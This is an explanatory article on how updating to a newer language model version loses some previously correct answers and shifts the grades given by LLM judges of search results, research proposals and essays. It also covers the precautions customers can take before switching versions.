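### Right answers lost in an update

Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, released between 2023 and 2025. They used six public tests, two each for multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K at school level and the harder MATH) and writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). The table shows the percentage of the old model's correctly answered questions that the new one got wrong.

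| Test | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| MBPP | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 cases. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it rose by 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro. The new model got 365 questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly, and got about 428 right that the old model had missed, so the answer changed on at least 26% of the 3,000 questions. The Mistral update raised accuracy on MATH by 1.8 points, but the new model missed 248 of the 449 questions that the old model had answered correctly.

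Many of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses. The models had to answer without working through the question, and their GPQA scores were not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guesses again among four options will, on average, lose three-quarters of its lucky answers. The Qwen results on school mathematics are a better guide to what happens to answers that were not lucky guesses, because the old models were already right most of the time.

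Further training of a single model can also make it gain and lose correct answers without much change in accuracy. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* reports that further training lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.37 points, the net result of 62 lost answers and 41 corrected ones.

### Predicting which answers an update will break

Sheng and Lu then asked whether anything measurable at the time of the answer could identify the negative flips. Some of their signals use one model, such as its confidence in its answer, the gap between its top two options, and how widely it spreads its attention over the input. Others compare the two versions:

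- the KL divergence (a distance between sets of probabilities) between their predictions
- likelihood drift, or how much more probable one version finds an answer than the other does
- the change in the networks' internal representation of the same text

The new model's confidence was the baseline, and another signal counted as useful only if adding it improved the prediction. Predictions were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen lost answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen kept one.

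On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely helped. On MATH, confidence scored only 0.57 to 0.68. Likelihood drift on the new model's answer added 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and almost nothing for the other two. On HumanEval, the effect of the same signal ranged from a loss of 0.112 to a gain of 0.215, but much of that range could be chance because the test had so few lost answers. Combining several signals that compare the versions rarely beat using the best one alone. The best signal depended on both the task and the update.

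These scores also depend on knowing which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. The new model is often also unsure about questions that the old one got wrong, which can't be negative flips.

A customer could use such a signal to send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. For Qwen 2 to 2.5 on school mathematics, doing this with confidence as the signal caught 40% of the lost answers. But going back also discards answers that only the new model gets right. In the three cases that Sheng and Lu report in detail, rerouting with signals that compare versions changed accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain is three programs out of 164, and Sheng and Lu chose the signal after seeing the results. The customer would also have to keep paying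 for both models.

### Language models that judge search results

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the output of other software. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied language models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, testing successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The passages came from search competitions in 2019 and 2020, and people had already graded all of them.

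The table covers a prompt called UMBRELA, which asks for the grade directly. Accuracy is the share of grades on the 2019 data that exactly matched the human grade. The last column shows the share of passages from both years that the old version graded correctly and the new one didn't.

| Update | Accuracy, old → new | Correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 2.3% |
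| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 23.0% → 35.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 58.1% → 42.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as the share of the old model's correct grades that became wrong after the update, but it must be a share of all passages. The old model, GPT-4o Mini, graded about 58% of passages correctly. Losing 28% of those correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20. The update therefore lost nearly half of the correct grades.

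Gemini Flash went from version 3.5 to 3.8 between May and September 2026, and the share of lost grades shrank as the changes became smaller. Moving to a new generation of GPT Mini or Qwen was much riskier, but the new models were also worse judges with this prompt. Overall, newer versions were not consistently better.

The team also tested a multi-step rubric called EXAM. A model writes a set of questions for each query, the judge rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each one, and a rule turns the ratings into a grade. The oldest version in each line wrote the questions, and the team reused them so that only the grading could change. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash lost 11.5% of correct grades with the rubric and 4.8% with the direct prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small change at any step can alter the final grade. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the lost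 grades in the Gemini Flash line, and in 18.3% of the rubric cases it found that the written reasoning was sound but the grade contradicted it. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the judges under test, but a manual check of 50 cases matched its classifications.

When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the rubric had the opposite effect, cutting the loss from 28.0% to 11.5%. This is partly because the old model had fewer correct grades to lose with the rubric (about 45% of passages). But even as a share of the old model's correct grades, the loss was only about a quarter with the rubric, compared with nearly half with the direct prompt.

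All the judges ran at a temperature of zero. To check for leftover noise, the team ran the Gemini Flash models three times, and accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. That rules out noise as the cause of the changes in accuracy. Individual grades could still have changed between repeats and cancelled out, which matters for a loss as small as 2.3%.

### When the judge decides a ranking

Yu and colleagues measured only single grades, and errors in those can average out in comparisons of whole search engines. Zhang and Yang (2026) studied a ranking directly in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. Their judges scored 220 to 300 machine-learning research proposals, and a program selected the top 30%. The table shows how much of that selection changed.

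| Update | Same version run twice (old, new) | Old version against new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 24%, 29% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 24%, 11% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 38%, 3% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | not run, 18% | 27% |

Much of the turnover happens without any update, because the judge gives slightly different scores on repeated runs. Zhang and Yang estimate that the update itself adds 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma, 14 for Mistral and about 9 for GPT. For Gemma and Mistral, adding these estimates to the average noise gives 52% and 34%, which don't match the table. The exact sizes are therefore doubtful, but the turnover exceeded the noise in every case.

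A new judge can differ from the old one in several ways, and each calls for a different response. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, which moved 33% of the proposals across the pass mark. Rescaling the old scores using 48 test proposals that both versions scored reduced this to 19%. Rescaling can't correct differences in how the two versions rank proposals, because it doesn't change the order of the old scores.

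Gemma 4 gave about the same average score as Gemma 3, but it scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher. Applying the same correction to every score can't fix that, so the team has to score every proposal again with the new judge. Gemma 4 also agreed with human reviewers more closely than the other five open judges did, so a large change in the ranking can be an improvement.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, so the top 30% depended on how the program broke ties. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects separated good proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the model worked normally on a code review test.

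### Essay graders that become stricter

In schools, a change in strictness matters even if the ranking stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. All five changes of version shifted the average score:

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
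| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 for grading would have seen its pupils' grades drop sharply, even if their writing had not changed. The school could not have predicted this from the models' correlation with human grades, which was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all of them.

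Sampling noise doesn't explain the shifts. The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation among repeated grades, depending on the model, but the 11 models that Sunkavalli also ran at a temperature of zero gave average scores within nine points of their usual ones. Asking a model repeatedly made its grade more consistent but no closer to the human grade.

### What customers can do

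The first precaution is to request a fixed, dated version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. This prevents the shifts above while the version is available, but that may not be long. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and the service refused further requests. Zhang and Yang also note that a provider can change how it runs a fixed version without telling anyone. Customers who run an open model on their own machines avoid both problems.

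Before switching, the customer can run both versions on the same sample of its own inputs. For a grader, a small sample can be enough, because a shift in strictness affects most of the scores. Sunkavalli found that scoring 20 essays under both versions would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang recommend a test of about 200 requests, including known good and known bad examples, with each request repeated to measure the noise. Their own small-sample test of GPT-5.5 estimated that 12.5% of proposals crossed the pass mark, but the figure for the full set was 33%.

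A difference in accuracy is harder to detect, because wins and losses cancel. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested 18 replacements of one judge by the next model up, using McNemar's test, which compares wins with losses. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference in only two, both from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to one with 4 billion. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases was significant. But a nonsignificant result doesn't show that two judges are interchangeable. The paper's smallest set of pairwise comparisons had 419 examples. If two judges differed on 42 of those and the new one won 25, its accuracy would be about two points higher, but a fair coin would give it at least 25 wins about one time in seven.

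The sample has to come from the customer's own work, as Mistral's failure on proposals and success on code review shows. If the test shows a shift in strictness, the customer can correct it with human-graded examples. In Sunkavalli's data, 100 human-graded essays per version reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing, with a typical error of about seven points. Correction works less well for individual pupils. With the strictest of the cheap models and a pass mark of 600, it cut the share of all essays that wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but another 16% then wrongly passed.
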